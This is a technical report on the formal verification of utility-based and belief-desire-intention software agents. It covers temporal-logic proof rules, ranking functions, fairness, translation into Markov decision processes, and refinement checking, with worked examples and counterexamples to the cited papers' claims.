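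The proof does not need the original guards at the ends of the range, because an agent that always moves towards 0 never tries to leave the range. It does not need the loop condition either, because it concerns only what happens before the agent reaches x = 0. If the loop runs for ever, the agent still reaches x = 0. Justice then keeps the agent moving, so it satisfies □◇(x = 0) but not ◇□(x = 0).

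### What relative completeness promises

A rule is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can prove every true property of the relevant form. According to Manna and Pnueli, the invariance rule is relatively complete, and so is a general response rule that also covers compassion.

Lehmann and colleagues prove their method complete by constructing a ranking function. A stretch of an execution is full if every transition that is enabled throughout it also occurs in it. Joining infinitely many full stretches end to end would give an infinite just execution. If every just execution terminates, no such chain exists, so the relation "a full stretch leads from s to s′" is well-founded and yields ranks. A second component of the rank identifies the helpful process. With finitely many states, finitely many ranks are enough. When a state has infinitely many successors, the proof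 may need ranks beyond the natural numbers. For instance, a program that picks any natural number and counts down from it needs an initial rank above every natural number.

This shows that suitable assertions and ranks exist, but Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether a convenient formal language can express them. *A Completeness Theorem for TLA* (2016) sets out what a stronger result has to assume: that there is a complete system for reasoning about single steps, that the language can express a program's strongest invariant, and that every well-founded order the language can express can be proved well-founded. It concedes that expressibility is the least reasonable of these assumptions. It also criticises a later proof by Manna and Pnueli for using the axiom of choice to pull a well-founded order "out of a hat", which works only if the language can express every set of states.

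The word "relative" refers to these assumptions. They are substantial for programs that use whole-number arithmetic, because Gödel showed that no workable set of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic. They are easy to meet for the counter agent, which has finitely many states, so a formula can list any set of states and a finite table can give the ranks. Every true response property of the agent therefore has a proof by the rule. But completeness does not help in finding the assertions and ranks, so much of the work on mechanising these proofs concerns that search.

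### Checking the premises by machine

The proof that x reaches 0 consists of 22 formulas without temporal operators. There is one for W1, fifteen for W2 (three assertions and five transitions), and three each for W3 and W4. Given the assertions, the helpful transitions and the ranks, a program can generate these formulas and pass them to a theorem prover.

The Stanford Temporal Prover (STeP) supports this kind of work. Manna (1996) writes in *Temporal Verification and Development of Reactive Programs* that his group wanted to automate as much of the development process as possible. Cunha and Barros wrote a Haskell prototype that generates conditions for STeP to prove. These conditions are temporal formulas about the underlying program, for example that its utility never changes, and they justify simplifying the agent's program. Proving a condition of the form □q, as in this example, uses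 the invariance rule.

For finite systems, model checking avoids the need to devise invariants and ranking functions, which Pnueli (2008), in *Abstraction for Progress*, lists as the work that deductive proof requires. To check ◇(x = 0) under justice, a model checker can look for a just execution that never visits x = 0:

1. Delete all the states with x = 0.
2. Divide the remaining reachable states into the largest possible groups in which every state can reach every other. Any infinite execution that avoids x = 0 eventually stays within one group.
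3. For each group and each just transition, look for a state in the group where the transition is disabled, or a step within the group in which it occurs. If every just transition passes this test, the group contains a just execution that violates the property.

The restricted agent has 40 reachable states with x ≠ 0. Each forms its own group, whose only internal step is idle. In each group a diligent transition is enabled but never occurs, so there is no counterexample. With the original guards, the 20 states with x > 0 form a single group. Transitions τ₁, τ₃ and τ₄ all occur in it and τ₂ is disabled, so the group passes the test. The walk between 1 and 2 is one of its just executions.

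Manna notes that in practice nobody would write a deductive proof for a finite-state program like his example, Peterson's algorithm for mutual exclusion, because automatic methods are available. He values such a proof because it gives insight into why the property holds. The counter agent's proof would also hold if x had no limits.

### Finding the proof automatically

An automatic prover for programs with infinitely many states has to find its own measure of progress. One way of making this easier is to use transition predicates, which relate an earlier state to a later one. For the restricted counter agent, two predicates are enough:

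- |x′| < |x|: x is closer to 0 than before.
- π = 0 ∧ π′ = 1: the agent was at the loop test and is now in the body.

Before the agent reaches 0, any sequence of one or more diligent steps satisfies at least one of the two predicates. Each predicate is a well-founded relation, because |x| cannot decrease forever and the second relation cannot hold twice in a row. If the agent never reached 0, then by Ramsey's theorem there would be infinitely many positions at which the same predicate related each earlier state to each later one, which is impossible for a well-founded relation. The prover therefore needs only several simple relations, rather than one function that combines them. With the original guards the method correctly fails, because the walk between 1 and 2 returns to its starting state after four steps and no well-founded relation relates a state to itself.

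This argument relies on justice when the prover merges each run of idle steps with the diligent step that follows, because the merge is valid only if the diligent step eventually comes. *Branching-time reasoning for programs* (Cook, Koskinen and Vardi, 2011) takes the broader approach of turning the verification of temporal properties into a program analysis problem. Existing analysis tools can then do the reasoning, including checking that required events eventually happen.

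Even when people supply the idea for a ranking function, a solver may be unable to handle it. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan and Shoham, 2024) addresses functions that count the members of a set or add up an unbounded number of terms, which first-order logic cannot express directly. It uses formulas that guarantee that some ranking function decreases, without defining the function. For example, if one process has left the set of unfinished processes and none has joined it, the number of unfinished processes has fallen, and a solver can check this without counting. Lotan and Shoham used this method to verify three protocols by Edsger Dijkstra that return a system to normal operation from any state.

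The design in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) is closer to the counter agent's problem because it searches for ranking functions under fairness-like assumptions. The aim is to prove that a system satisfies each of its guarantees infinitely often if its environment satisfies each of the assumptions infinitely often. A strategy consists of parts, each responsible for one guarantee. For each part, a solver searches for two small functions that work on a set of concrete cases:

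- r gives the rank. The solver builds it from a grammar of linear expressions whose coefficients are positive integers.
- l selects one of the assumptions. The solver builds it as a decision tree.

l corresponds to the choice of a helpful transition in Manna's rule. If there is at most one assumption, l is fixed and the solver looks only for r. The counter agent would fall under this simpler case, since its justice conditions reduce to the single assumption that it keeps acting while it can. The search does not insist that r generalise the ranking functions of the individual cases, because simple functions turned out to be easier to find in practice without that restriction.

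*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to propose the ranking functions. The model adds assertions to a loop's code, along with ghost variables that keep track of the rank. A checker then tests whether the candidate has the properties that its type of ranking function requires, and whether the original program terminates under it. The possible types include a single function, a sequence of functions for successive phases, and a lexicographic combination like the pairs in INC. Because the checker tests each candidate independently of the model, a bad proposal wastes time but does not lead to a false proof. The method addresses ordinary termination, so using it on the counter agent would require merging the idle steps first.

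An algorithm can also search for a lexicographic rank one component at a time. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) gives such an algorithm for a class of properties that includes all those expressible in linear temporal logic. The algorithm keeps a set of unresolved parts of the problem and goes through an ordered list of subsets. For each subset, it uses a solver to search for a ranking function that resolves it. If the solver finds one, that function becomes the next component of the rank, and the algorithm removes the subset and starts again with the rest. If the solver finds none within its time limit, the algorithm tries the next subset. When no subset works, it reports failure, which may mean only that the time limit was too short or that the search was restricted to functions that were too simple.

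Other researchers want better tools for proofs that people write interactively. One established technique is to show that a simpler system, the specification, can match each step of the program. *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) points out that this does not immediately work for liveness, because both systems may then have fairness conditions that the matching must respect. The problem is easier when only the specification has a fairness condition. The counter agent is an example of the harder case, since its proof assumes justice and must show that x reaches 0. For that case, the paper introduces two new ways of matching steps, double delay simulation and repeated delay simulation.

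## Turning a utility-based program into an ordinary one

The proof that x reaches 0 used guards that the designer's program does not have. Manna and Pnueli's rules apply to one transition at a time, whereas a preference is between whole executions, so the guards must encode the agent's choices before the rules can be used. Cunha and Barros therefore compile the agent into an SPL program that has no utility function and whose just executions are meant to be exactly the ones the agent prefers. Compiling also brings the agent closer to running on a computer. SPL has no compiler, but they expect one for the few statements involved to be straightforward to write.

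To find the new guards, they treat the program as a decision problem of a kind that operations researchers have studied since the 1950s.

### From transition system to Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models an agent that repeatedly observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. It consists of ⟨S, A, P, R⟩:

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
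- P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Solving such a process means finding a strategy, a rule for choosing actions, that does best by some criterion, such as the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted.

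Cunha and Barros build the process from the agent's transition system in four steps:

1. The states stay the same, and the transitions become the actions.
2. Every transition in their language has at most one successor in any state, so P(s, τ, s′) is 1 if s′ is in τ(s) and 0 otherwise.
3. The reward for a transition is the change in utility that it brings, u(s′) − u(s). If τ is disabled at s, its reward is −∞, so that the agent never chooses it.
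4. The idle transition counts as enabled only in states where no diligent transition is enabled.

When the counter agent is inside its loop with x = 2, lowering x has reward 1 and raising it has reward −1. The other three transitions, including the idle one, have reward −∞.

The fourth step replaces justice, because a Markov decision process has no fairness conditions. For a single agent, justice only forbids idling for ever while a diligent transition is enabled, but after this step the agent cannot idle at all while it can act. If it could still idle, the agent that owes a payment would idle for ever and collect 0 rather than pay and collect −1. This step also leaves every state with at least one action that has a finite reward, so the infinite penalties never affect the value of the best choice.

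The rewards are changes in utility, so their discounted sum is the quantity D that the discounted criterion maximises. Without discounting, the first n rewards add up to u(sₙ) − u(s₀), so look-at-end corresponds to maximising the total reward.

An agent's program is therefore also a compact description of a Markov decision process. The only similar language Cunha and Barros knew of was DTGolog, which builds on logic programming and requires the programmer to specify probabilities and rewards directly. They concede that DTGolog is more powerful, but they think programmers will find a utility function easier to write than rewards, and that probabilities are often difficult or impossible to supply.

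### Keeping every equally good action

Most methods for solving a Markov decision process return one best action for each state. A program built from such a solution would have only one execution from each initial state, apart from variants with idle steps, but a utility-based agent may have many preferred executions that differ in how they resolve ties. Cunha and Barros therefore assign each state s the set of all its best actions, called Best(s) here. Economists call the same device a policy correspondence, as in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009).

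Cunha and Barros considered two alternatives, a randomised strategy and a strategy with memory. The randomised strategy would need a probability for each tied action, which the agent's program does not specify. The strategy with memory could base its choice on the past, but it would have to store the past in extra variables, so the new program's states would differ from the original's.

Cunha and Barros build the new program by adding a condition to each diligent transition τ, so that it can be taken only in a state s where τ is in Best(s). The variables and initial states don't change. The idle transition becomes available everywhere again, every diligent transition is just, and no transition is compassionate. A graph rewriting algorithm then turns this transition system back into program text. They state that this is always possible for the statements of their language, and that they chose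 its syntax mainly for this reason.

### Value iteration on the counter agent

For the discounted criterion, Cunha and Barros use value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced. They give no worked example, so the figures below were calculated for this report, using the counter agent with discount factor g = 0.9.

Let V(s) be the largest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can collect from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which τ(s) stands for the single successor of s:

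```
V(s) = max over τ of [ R(s, τ) + g · V(τ(s)) ]
```

Value iteration starts with V = 0 in every state. Each sweep computes the right-hand side from the old values and uses the results as the new ones. In the table, "test" means π = 0 and "body" means π = 1.

| Sweep | test, x = 1 | body, x = 1 | test, x = 2 | body, x = 2 | test, x = 3 | body, x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
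| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 2.47 |

The first sweep takes into account only the next step, the second the next two, and so on. The values settle from x = 0 outwards, and after 20 sweeps they are exact for every state. They become exact because every best execution soon reaches a state from which there is nothing more to gain. In general, value iteration only approaches the true values.

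With the final values one can compare the two branches in the loop body:

| x | Value of raising x | Value of lowering x | Best(s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2.47 | lower |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.81 | lower |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | lower |
| 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | both |
| −1 | 1 | 0.47 | raise |

At x = 2, lowering x increases utility by 1 immediately and leads to the test with x = 1, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. Raising x reduces utility by 1 and leads to the test with x = 3, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 2.22, or about 1.00. The value of this bad move is still positive because the agent can then gain utility by returning from 3.

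The particular discount factor does not matter to this agent. For x from 1 to 9, lowering x is better than raising it by 2 − g²ˣ − g²ˣ⁺², which is positive for every g between 0 and 1. The new program is therefore the same for all of them:

```
variable: x, an integer from −10 to 10

as long as x ≠ 0, repeat:
    raise x by 1    (guard: x ≤ 0)
  or
    lower x by 1    (guard: x ≥ 0)
```

Cunha and Barros present this program as the translation of the original agent, which looks one step ahead. The greedy rule produces the same guards.

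Both guards allow x = 0 because the two branches tie there. The agent is never in the loop body with x = 0, so the guards x < 0 and x > 0 would give the counter agent exactly the same executions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes strategies that are optimal for given starting points, which may choose badly in states they never visit, from uniformly optimal strategies, which do as well as possible from every state. Most algorithms return uniformly optimal strategies.

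### The equivalence claim, premise by premise

Cunha and Barros claim that the new program has exactly the preferred executions of the old one, but they leave the proof to future work. The claim has three premises.

The first two hold. Each transition has at most one successor once the omitted conjunct x′ = x is restored to the loop transitions, and justice rules out only executions in which the agent idles forever while it can act.

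The third premise, that sets of actions without memory can generate all the preferred executions, is less secure. Cunha and Barros write that well-known results "seem to indicate" it for their three criteria, but those results are weaker. Gimbert, in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, lists several ways of valuing an infinite run, including discounted and total reward, for which every Markov decision process has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and needs no memory. The existence of one such strategy doesn't imply that choosing freely among the best actions in each state produces every optimal execution, or that it produces only optimal ones.

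For discounting, both do follow. Take any execution that repeats a state only at its end, and write Rₜ for the reward of its step at position t. Define the loss at that position as

```
loss(t) = V(sₜ) − [ Rₜ + g · V(sₜ₊₁) ]
```

By the Bellman equation, a loss is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the step belongs to Best(sₜ). Now multiply each loss by gᵗ and add up the first n. Most of the terms in V cancel:

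```
Σ(t<n) gᵗ · loss(t) = V(s₀) − gⁿ · V(sₙ) − Σ(t<n) gᵗ · Rₜ
```

V has only finitely many values, so gⁿ · V(sₙ) approaches 0 as n grows, and the last sum approaches D. In the limit, V(s₀) − D equals the discounted sum of all the losses. An execution therefore attains the maximum V(s₀) exactly when all its steps are in Best. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class notes on SLP's Section 4.1 The Principle of Optimality* (2003) prove a more general theorem that also covers unbounded values. When the maximum is finite, a plan attains it if and only if the plan satisfies the Bellman equation at every step and gⁿ · V(sₙ) tends to 0.

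The just executions of the new program are the just executions of the old one whose diligent steps all belong to Best, and those are the preferred ones. Wherever the old agent can act, Best(s) contains at least one transition, and all its members are diligent. The new program can therefore act in the same states, and the justice condition rules out the same endless idling in both. An execution does not record which transition occurred when two lead to the same successor, but this doesn't matter, because both earn the same reward and Best contains both or neither. The argument assumes that the criterion compares only executions with the same initial state.

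The claim also holds for look-ahead 1, as long as we use the repaired preference relation, under which the preferred executions are exactly the greedy ones. Best(s) then contains the transitions that lead to the highest utility available at the next step.

### A counterexample for final utility

The claim fails for look-at-end. The counterexample and the repair below are original analysis, not taken from Cunha and Barros. Consider this agent:

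```
variables: d and y, each 0 or 1; d starts at 0
utility: d
decision criterion: final utility

as long as d = 0, repeat:
    change y to 1 − y
  or
    set d to 1
```

The agent can toggle y any number of times before it sets d to 1 and leaves the loop, and every execution that leaves the loop ends with utility 1. An execution that toggles y forever stays at utility 0. Every just execution has a final utility, so look-at-end applies, and it ranks the executions that toggle y finitely many times above those that toggle it forever.

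No choice of Best produces exactly these executions. Some preferred executions toggle at y = 0 and again at y = 1, some set d to 1 at y = 0, and others set it at y = 1, so Best must allow both actions in both states. But the new program can then toggle forever, and that execution is just, because the agent never idles, but not preferred. Excluding toggling at y = 0 or at y = 1 rules out this execution, but also rules out every preferred execution that toggles twice.

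Discounting, unlike final utility, makes a delayed gain worth less. With g = 0.9, setting d to 1 in the loop body is worth 1, while toggling first is worth only 0.81. Under final utility, toggling once more does not reduce the gain, so the agent can postpone it forever without making a mistake at any single step.

In the theory of Markov decision processes, the two conditions are called thrifty and equalizing. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023) states that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is both. A thrifty strategy makes no irremediable mistakes, and an equalizing one brings the system to states where little reward is left to collect. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, which is true of this agent because d never falls. Toggling forever is thrifty, since the utility 1 remains attainable throughout, but it is not equalizing, since the agent never collects it. In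 a finite process with discounting, every strategy is equalizing because the factor gⁿ makes the remaining gain vanish, so the proof for discounting needed only Best.

In *Total Reward Criteria*, Feinberg traces the two conditions to work by Dubins and Savage and by Hordijk, and calls the first "conserving". He credits Blackwell and Krylov with proving that finite processes have an optimal strategy without memory. The toggling agent also has such a strategy, which is to set d to 1 immediately, but that strategy doesn't generate the other preferred executions.

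We can repair the translation by keeping both actions in Best and making the transition that sets d to 1 compassionate. In an execution that toggles forever, this transition is enabled infinitely often, each time the agent is in the loop body, but never occurs, so compassion excludes the execution. It excludes no preferred execution, because the transition is never enabled again once d is 1. The repair adds one member to the new program's set of compassionate transitions, which Cunha and Barros always leave empty. It works for the transition system, but the program text would need a richer language, because no statement in their subset of SPL carries a compassion condition.

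A similar repair is possible for any program to which look-at-end applies:

- Let v(s) be the highest final utility attainable from s, and let Best(s) contain every step that keeps v the same. A preferred execution takes only such steps, because v can never rise again once it has fallen.
- Any execution eventually stays within a group of states that can all reach each other, or in a terminated or deadlocked state, where the utility equals v. All states in such a group have the same utility. Otherwise the agent could go back and forth between two of them for ever, and that just execution would have no final utility.
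- If the utility of a group is below v, then from each of its states some path leads out of it without lowering v. Require compassion, state by state, for one step that brings the agent closer to the exit. The agent then cannot stay in the group for ever.
- A preferred execution visits these groups only finitely often, so it meets the new conditions automatically.

Research on controller synthesis has found the same limit on what banning single steps can achieve. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, study games between a controller and its environment, and describe whole sets of winning strategies by conditions on steps. If the controller only has to stay within a set of safe states, the winning strategies are exactly those that obey a ban on steps from winning states to losing ones. If the controller has to visit some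 set of states infinitely often, they add "live groups" of steps. If play passes infinitely often through a state where a step of the group begins, the controller must take some step of the group infinitely often. For the toggling agent, the two steps that set d to 1, one from y = 0 and one from y = 1, form a live group. In the worst case, computing these conditions takes no longer than solving the game in the ordinary way.

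Live groups need to be modified when both players move at once. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) explains that progress may then depend on the opponent's simultaneous choice, and the controller can ensure progress only by randomising over all the actions that might help.

The same division appears when the objective is numerical. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) considers games in which each step adds to or subtracts from a running total. If the total must never become negative, a rule that uses the current total to decide whether to permit a step captures every winning strategy. If the objective depends on the long-run average, the same kind of rule captures all winning strategies that use finite memory, but only some of the others. As with final utility, a condition on the limit allows detours that no local rule can describe exactly.

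### The number of states

Even where the translation is correct, it takes a lot of computation. The number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The counter agent has 63 states, but it would have about 257 million with six variables like x instead of one. Cunha and Barros consider it almost impossible in practice to compile programs of a reasonable size this way, and they propose two remedies.

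The first approach is to solve a smaller process that leads to the same decisions. Cunha and Barros favour the algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997). It groups states with equal rewards, then splits the groups until, for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. The groups become the states of the smaller process. The algorithm can work on a compact description of the original process, so it never has to list all the original states. Cunha and Barros report preliminary results with a "huge reduction" for most programs, but they give no figures.

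Minimisation would reduce the counter agent only slightly, from 63 states to 43. The 21 states at the final location merge into one because the agent can only idle there with reward 0, but every other state differs from the rest in its distance from 0, its sign or its location. Minimisation helps much more when a program has variables that do not affect the decision. If the counter agent also had a variable z with 21 values that it never used, it would have 1,323 states, and minimisation would still reduce them to 43.

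### Four refinement rules

In the second remedy, the designer avoids the Markov decision process by rewriting the program in small steps until no utility function is left. Each step should preserve the preferred executions, and some steps are allowed only if the underlying program P′ satisfies a temporal condition. In the table, U is the utility expression, P′ ⊨ φ means P′ satisfies φ, and U[x := e] is the utility after assigning e to x.

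| Rule | Decision criterion | Condition | Permitted change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any | P′ ⊨ ∃k □(U = k) | remove the utility function and the criterion |
| 2 | look-at-end | for some k, P′ ⊨ ◇□(U = k) | remove the utility function and the criterion |
| 3 | look-at-end or look-ahead | U = F + K, and P′ ⊨ ∃k □(K = k) | replace U by F |
| 4 | look-ahead 1 | P′ ⊨ □(at the choice ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ → U[x₁ := e₁] > U[x₂ := e₂]) | strengthen the second guard from c₂ to c₂ ∧ ¬c₁ |

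Rule 4 covers a choice between two branches that begin with guarded assignments, x₁ := e₁ with guard c₁ and x₂ := e₂ with guard c₂. If the first is better whenever both are possible, the agent needs the second only when the first is impossible.

Rules 1 and 2 put "some k" in different places. In rule 1, each execution may have its own k. This difference matters when, for example, the utility is a variable z that can start at any value and never changes. Different executions can then have different utilities, but executions with the same initial state have the same utility, so the agent's choices cannot change it.

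Rule 2 requires the same k for all executions. If k could differ between executions, the condition would require only that every execution has a final utility. An agent that can set d to 1 or 5 and then stops would meet this weaker condition, but without its utility function d, it could end with d = 1. An agent with utility −x that lowers x from 10 by 1 or 2 at a time until it reaches 0 does satisfy the rule. Its final utility is 0 whichever steps it takes, so the designer can remove the utility function.

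Rule 2 requires one value for all executions, although it would be enough if executions with the same initial state agreed. Rule 3 sometimes helps when this requirement is not met. If the utility in the last example were z − x, with z as before, rule 2 would not apply at first, but rule 3 could remove z. Cunha and Barros do not offer rule 3 for the discounted criterion. That seems unnecessarily cautious, because their discounted sum uses only changes in utility, and a constant part drops out of every change.

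The invariance rule can prove the side conditions of rules 1, 3 and 4, but rule 2 needs a liveness proof. Neither the main translation nor any of these rules comes with a proof.

Rule 4 does not apply to the counter agent, because neither branch is better for every x that the agent can have at that point. With raising x as the first branch, the rule's condition requires −|x + 1| > −|x − 1| whenever both branches are possible, which is true only for negative x. At x = 3, for example, it would require −4 > −2. With lowering x as the first branch, the condition is true only for positive x. If the designer restricted the initial values to x ≥ 0, x would be positive whenever the agent was in the loop, and rule 4 would apply with lowering x first. The guard for raising x would then become x ≠ 10 ∧ x = −10, which is never true for positive x, so the agent could only lower x.

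A small extension would cover the original agent as well. This is again original analysis. Instead of proving that one branch is always better, put the comparison into the guards:

- first branch: c₁ ∧ (¬c₂ ∨ U[x₁ := e₁] ≥ U[x₂ := e₂])
- second branch: c₂ ∧ (¬c₁ ∨ U[x₂ := e₂] ≥ U[x₁ := e₁])

Each branch may run when the other is impossible or no better, which is how a greedy agent behaves. For the counter agent, these guards simplify to x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, the same guards the Markov decision process produced. The rule needs no side condition or list of states, and it lets either branch run when they tie. But it works only for look-ahead 1, because criteria that look further ahead depend on values that the next assignment alone does not determine.

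For such criteria, a later paper, *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023), suggests another way to avoid listing states. It starts from programs with both random steps and free choices, and looks for a way to resolve the choices that meets a bound on some expected outcome, such as the final value of a variable. It reasons backwards through the program text, as in a proof of correctness. For a program without loops, this yields a suitable strategy directly. For a loop, the user has to supply an invariant, much as in a deductive proof, but the number of states may be infinite. The strategies select one action per state, so they would give a designer an agent that meets the bound, but not the full set of preferred executions that Cunha and Barros wanted to keep.

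## Fair executions of agents with beliefs and plans

Cunha and Barros narrow an agent's choices by computing which of them serve its utility function. In many agent languages, the designer narrows them by writing plans. These languages follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires that it tries to fulfil, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses such an agent partly because a model checker can examine the same program that will run. The model checker can verify, for example, that the agent eventually believes it has reached its goal, but not that the belief is true.

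In *Model-Checking Agent Refinement*, Aştefănoaei and de Boer (2008) applied Manna and Pnueli's fairness conditions to agents with beliefs and plans. They describe an agent twice, first by what it can do and then by its plans, and check that the fair behaviour of the second description is also fair behaviour of the first. The agents have no utility function, so any progress has to come from the plans and the fairness conditions.

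### Two descriptions of one agent

The abstract language is BUnity, named after UNITY, an earlier design method. A BUnity agent has initial beliefs and a set of actions, each with a precondition and an effect on the beliefs. A separate, task-specific condition determines when the agent may use an action. At each step the agent performs any possible action, in no particular order.

In the example, block C starts on block A, and A and B stand on the floor. The agent can build a tower with B on A and C on B, or clean the floor. In plain notation:

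```
move(x, y, z)   precondition: x is on y; x and z are free
                effect: x is on z, y becomes free,
                        z is no longer free (unless it is the floor)
clean           precondition: the floor is not clean
                effect: the floor is clean

while the tower is unfinished: any move
at any time: clean
```

The effect of a move follows the published code because the definition in the paper's figure never frees the block that x leaves. Under that definition, A would remain blocked after C moved off it, and the agent could never build the tower.

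The concrete language, BUpL (Belief Update programming Language), adds plans, which put actions in order, and repair rules, which replace a plan whose next action is impossible:

```
mission      = keep-clean or rearrange
keep-clean   = clean, then keep-clean
rearrange    = move(B, floor, A), then move(C, floor, B)

repair 1: if x is on y, switch to move(x, y, floor), then rearrange
repair 2: in any state, switch to mission
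```

Suppose the agent begins with rearrange. It cannot put B on A because C is on A, so the plan fails. Repair 1, with C for x and A for y, moves C to the floor, and the agent then builds the tower. Calling a plan or applying a repair rule is a silent step, which changes the agent's plan but not its beliefs or anything an observer could see.

### Refinement and the product of two agents

A trace is the sequence of visible actions in an execution. The concrete agent refines the abstract one if each of its traces is also a trace of the abstract agent. With fairness, every fair trace of the concrete agent must also be a fair trace of the abstract agent.

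There may be infinitely many traces, so Aştefănoaei and de Boer compare single steps instead. A weak simulation is a relation R between the states of the concrete agent and those of the abstract agent that includes the pair of initial states. Whenever s R s′ and the concrete agent can go from s to t by a visible action a, with any number of silent steps before and after it, the abstract agent must be able to go from s′ to some t′ by a in the same way, with t R t′.

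Simulation implies refinement, but refinement does not always imply simulation. Suppose one system performs action a and then chooses between b and c, while another commits to b or c when it performs a. The two have the same traces, but the second cannot simulate the first because only one of b and c is available to it after a. Refinement does imply simulation if the abstract system is deterministic, meaning that the state and action together determine the next state. BUnity agents are deterministic in this sense, even though they choose their actions freely, so simulation and refinement are equivalent for them.

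A model checker looks for a simulation by exploring the product of the two agents. Each state of the product pairs a state of the concrete agent with a state of the abstract agent. Whenever the concrete agent performs a visible action, the abstract agent must perform the same one. If it cannot, the pair is a deadlock of the product, even though the concrete agent could continue alone. Without fairness conditions, the concrete agent refines a deterministic abstract agent exactly when the product has no reachable deadlock.

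This search may never end if the agents have infinitely many possible beliefs. A single function symbol is enough, since an agent can then believe p(0), p(s(0)), p(s(s(0))) and so on. *An Executable Theory of Multi-Agent Systems Refinement* (Aştefănoaei, 2011) shows that BUnity can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide every such case.

### Why plans need compassion

Aştefănoaei and de Boer use three fairness conditions. Two are justice conditions, just₁ on the abstract agent's actions and just₂ on the concrete agent's repair rules. The third is a compassion condition on the concrete agent's plans.

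When rearrange fails because C is on A, both repair rules apply. If the agent always uses repair 2, it restarts its mission, fails again and never frees A. The condition of repair 1 depends only on the agent's beliefs about where the blocks are, which do not change during this loop. Repair 1 therefore stays enabled, and justice requires the agent to use it.

Suppose that all three blocks are on the floor, the floor is clean, and the agent starts its mission. If it picks keep-clean, it commits to that plan before finding that cleaning is impossible. Repair 2 then returns it to the mission, where it can pick keep-clean again. The agent can choose rearrange each time it returns to the mission, but not while it is inside the failed plan. If it repeats this loop forever, choosing rearrange is enabled infinitely often but never continuously, so justice allows the loop and compassion excludes it.

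Cunha and Barros's language avoids this trap by making the choice of a branch and its first statement a single step.

The argument for compassion depends on what "enabled" means for a plan. In the 2008 paper, a plan is enabled when the precondition of its first action is true. For rearrange, the precondition is that B is on the floor and A and B are free. This remains true throughout the loop, so justice would be enough under that definition. Aştefănoaei's later definition also refers to the agent's current plan, which fits the argument better.

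### The check in Maude

Aştefănoaei and de Boer wrote both languages in Maude, a system that executes a specification by rewriting expressions according to rules and that includes a model checker for temporal logic. They asked whether the product satisfies

(compassionate ∧ just₂) → (just₁ ∧ □¬deadlock).

Maude returned "true" after 38,617 rewrites and 670 milliseconds of processor time. The paper concludes that the fair executions of the concrete agent refine those of the abstract agent.

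The formula has a weakness, according to this report's own analysis, because a deadlock in the product can make the formula's premise false. Suppose a concrete agent performs a once and then b forever, while the abstract agent performs a and stops. After a, the product is stuck in a state where b remains enabled for the concrete agent but never occurs. This execution is unfair, so the premise is false and the formula is true. Yet the concrete agent alone has the fair trace a, b, b, b, ..., which the abstract agent lacks.

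The remedy is to check □¬deadlock for all executions of the product and keep the fairness premise only for just₁. For □¬deadlock, checking all executions gives the same result as checking only the fair ones, because justice and compassion are feasible for the concrete agent, so any finite sequence of steps that leads to a mismatch has a fair continuation.

The tower example passes the stricter deadlock test because the concrete agent moves blocks only until the tower stands, and the abstract agent allows every such move. This holds only if a finished plan does not count as a failed one. Otherwise, repair 1 could take C off B again, which the abstract agent forbids. Aştefănoaei's later version of the repair mechanism makes this condition explicit by applying only to plans that still have an action to perform.

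### Does justice build the tower?

Aştefănoaei and de Boer report that without fairness, the abstract agent may never build the tower, because it can clean the floor forever. They report that with justice it always builds it, because Maude returned "true" for just₁ → ◇(tower).

The claim is false for the abstract agent on its own. This test, too, is original analysis. Let the agent clean the floor once and then repeat these four moves:

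| Arrangement | Possible moves | Move taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C on A, B on the floor | C to the floor, C onto B, B onto C | C to the floor |
| all on the floor | any block onto any other | B onto C |
| B on C, A on the floor | B to the floor, B onto A, A onto B | B to the floor |
| all on the floor | any block onto any other | C onto A |

No move is possible in every row. A cannot move in the first row because C is on it, and C cannot move in the third because B is on it. B stands on the floor in the first row and on C in the third, so none of its moves is possible in both. Cleaning is impossible once it has been done. The agent's behaviour therefore satisfies justice, even though the tower never appears.

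The result does not depend on how one reads the definition of just₁:

- If the condition applies to each move separately, as in Aştefănoaei's later version, the argument above shows that the cycle is just.
- If it applies to "move" as one action, as the 2008 formula suggests, the cycle is just because the agent moves a block at every step.
- The 2008 text counts an action as taken wherever the abstract agent could take it. Read literally, this makes every execution just. The published code looks at the last action performed instead, which gives one of the two cases above.

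An even shorter cycle works if moves from different places count as different moves, as they do in the published notation. The agent can carry C from A to B and back forever. Aştefănoaei and de Boer mention this pair of moves as pointless behaviour that the abstract agent allows.

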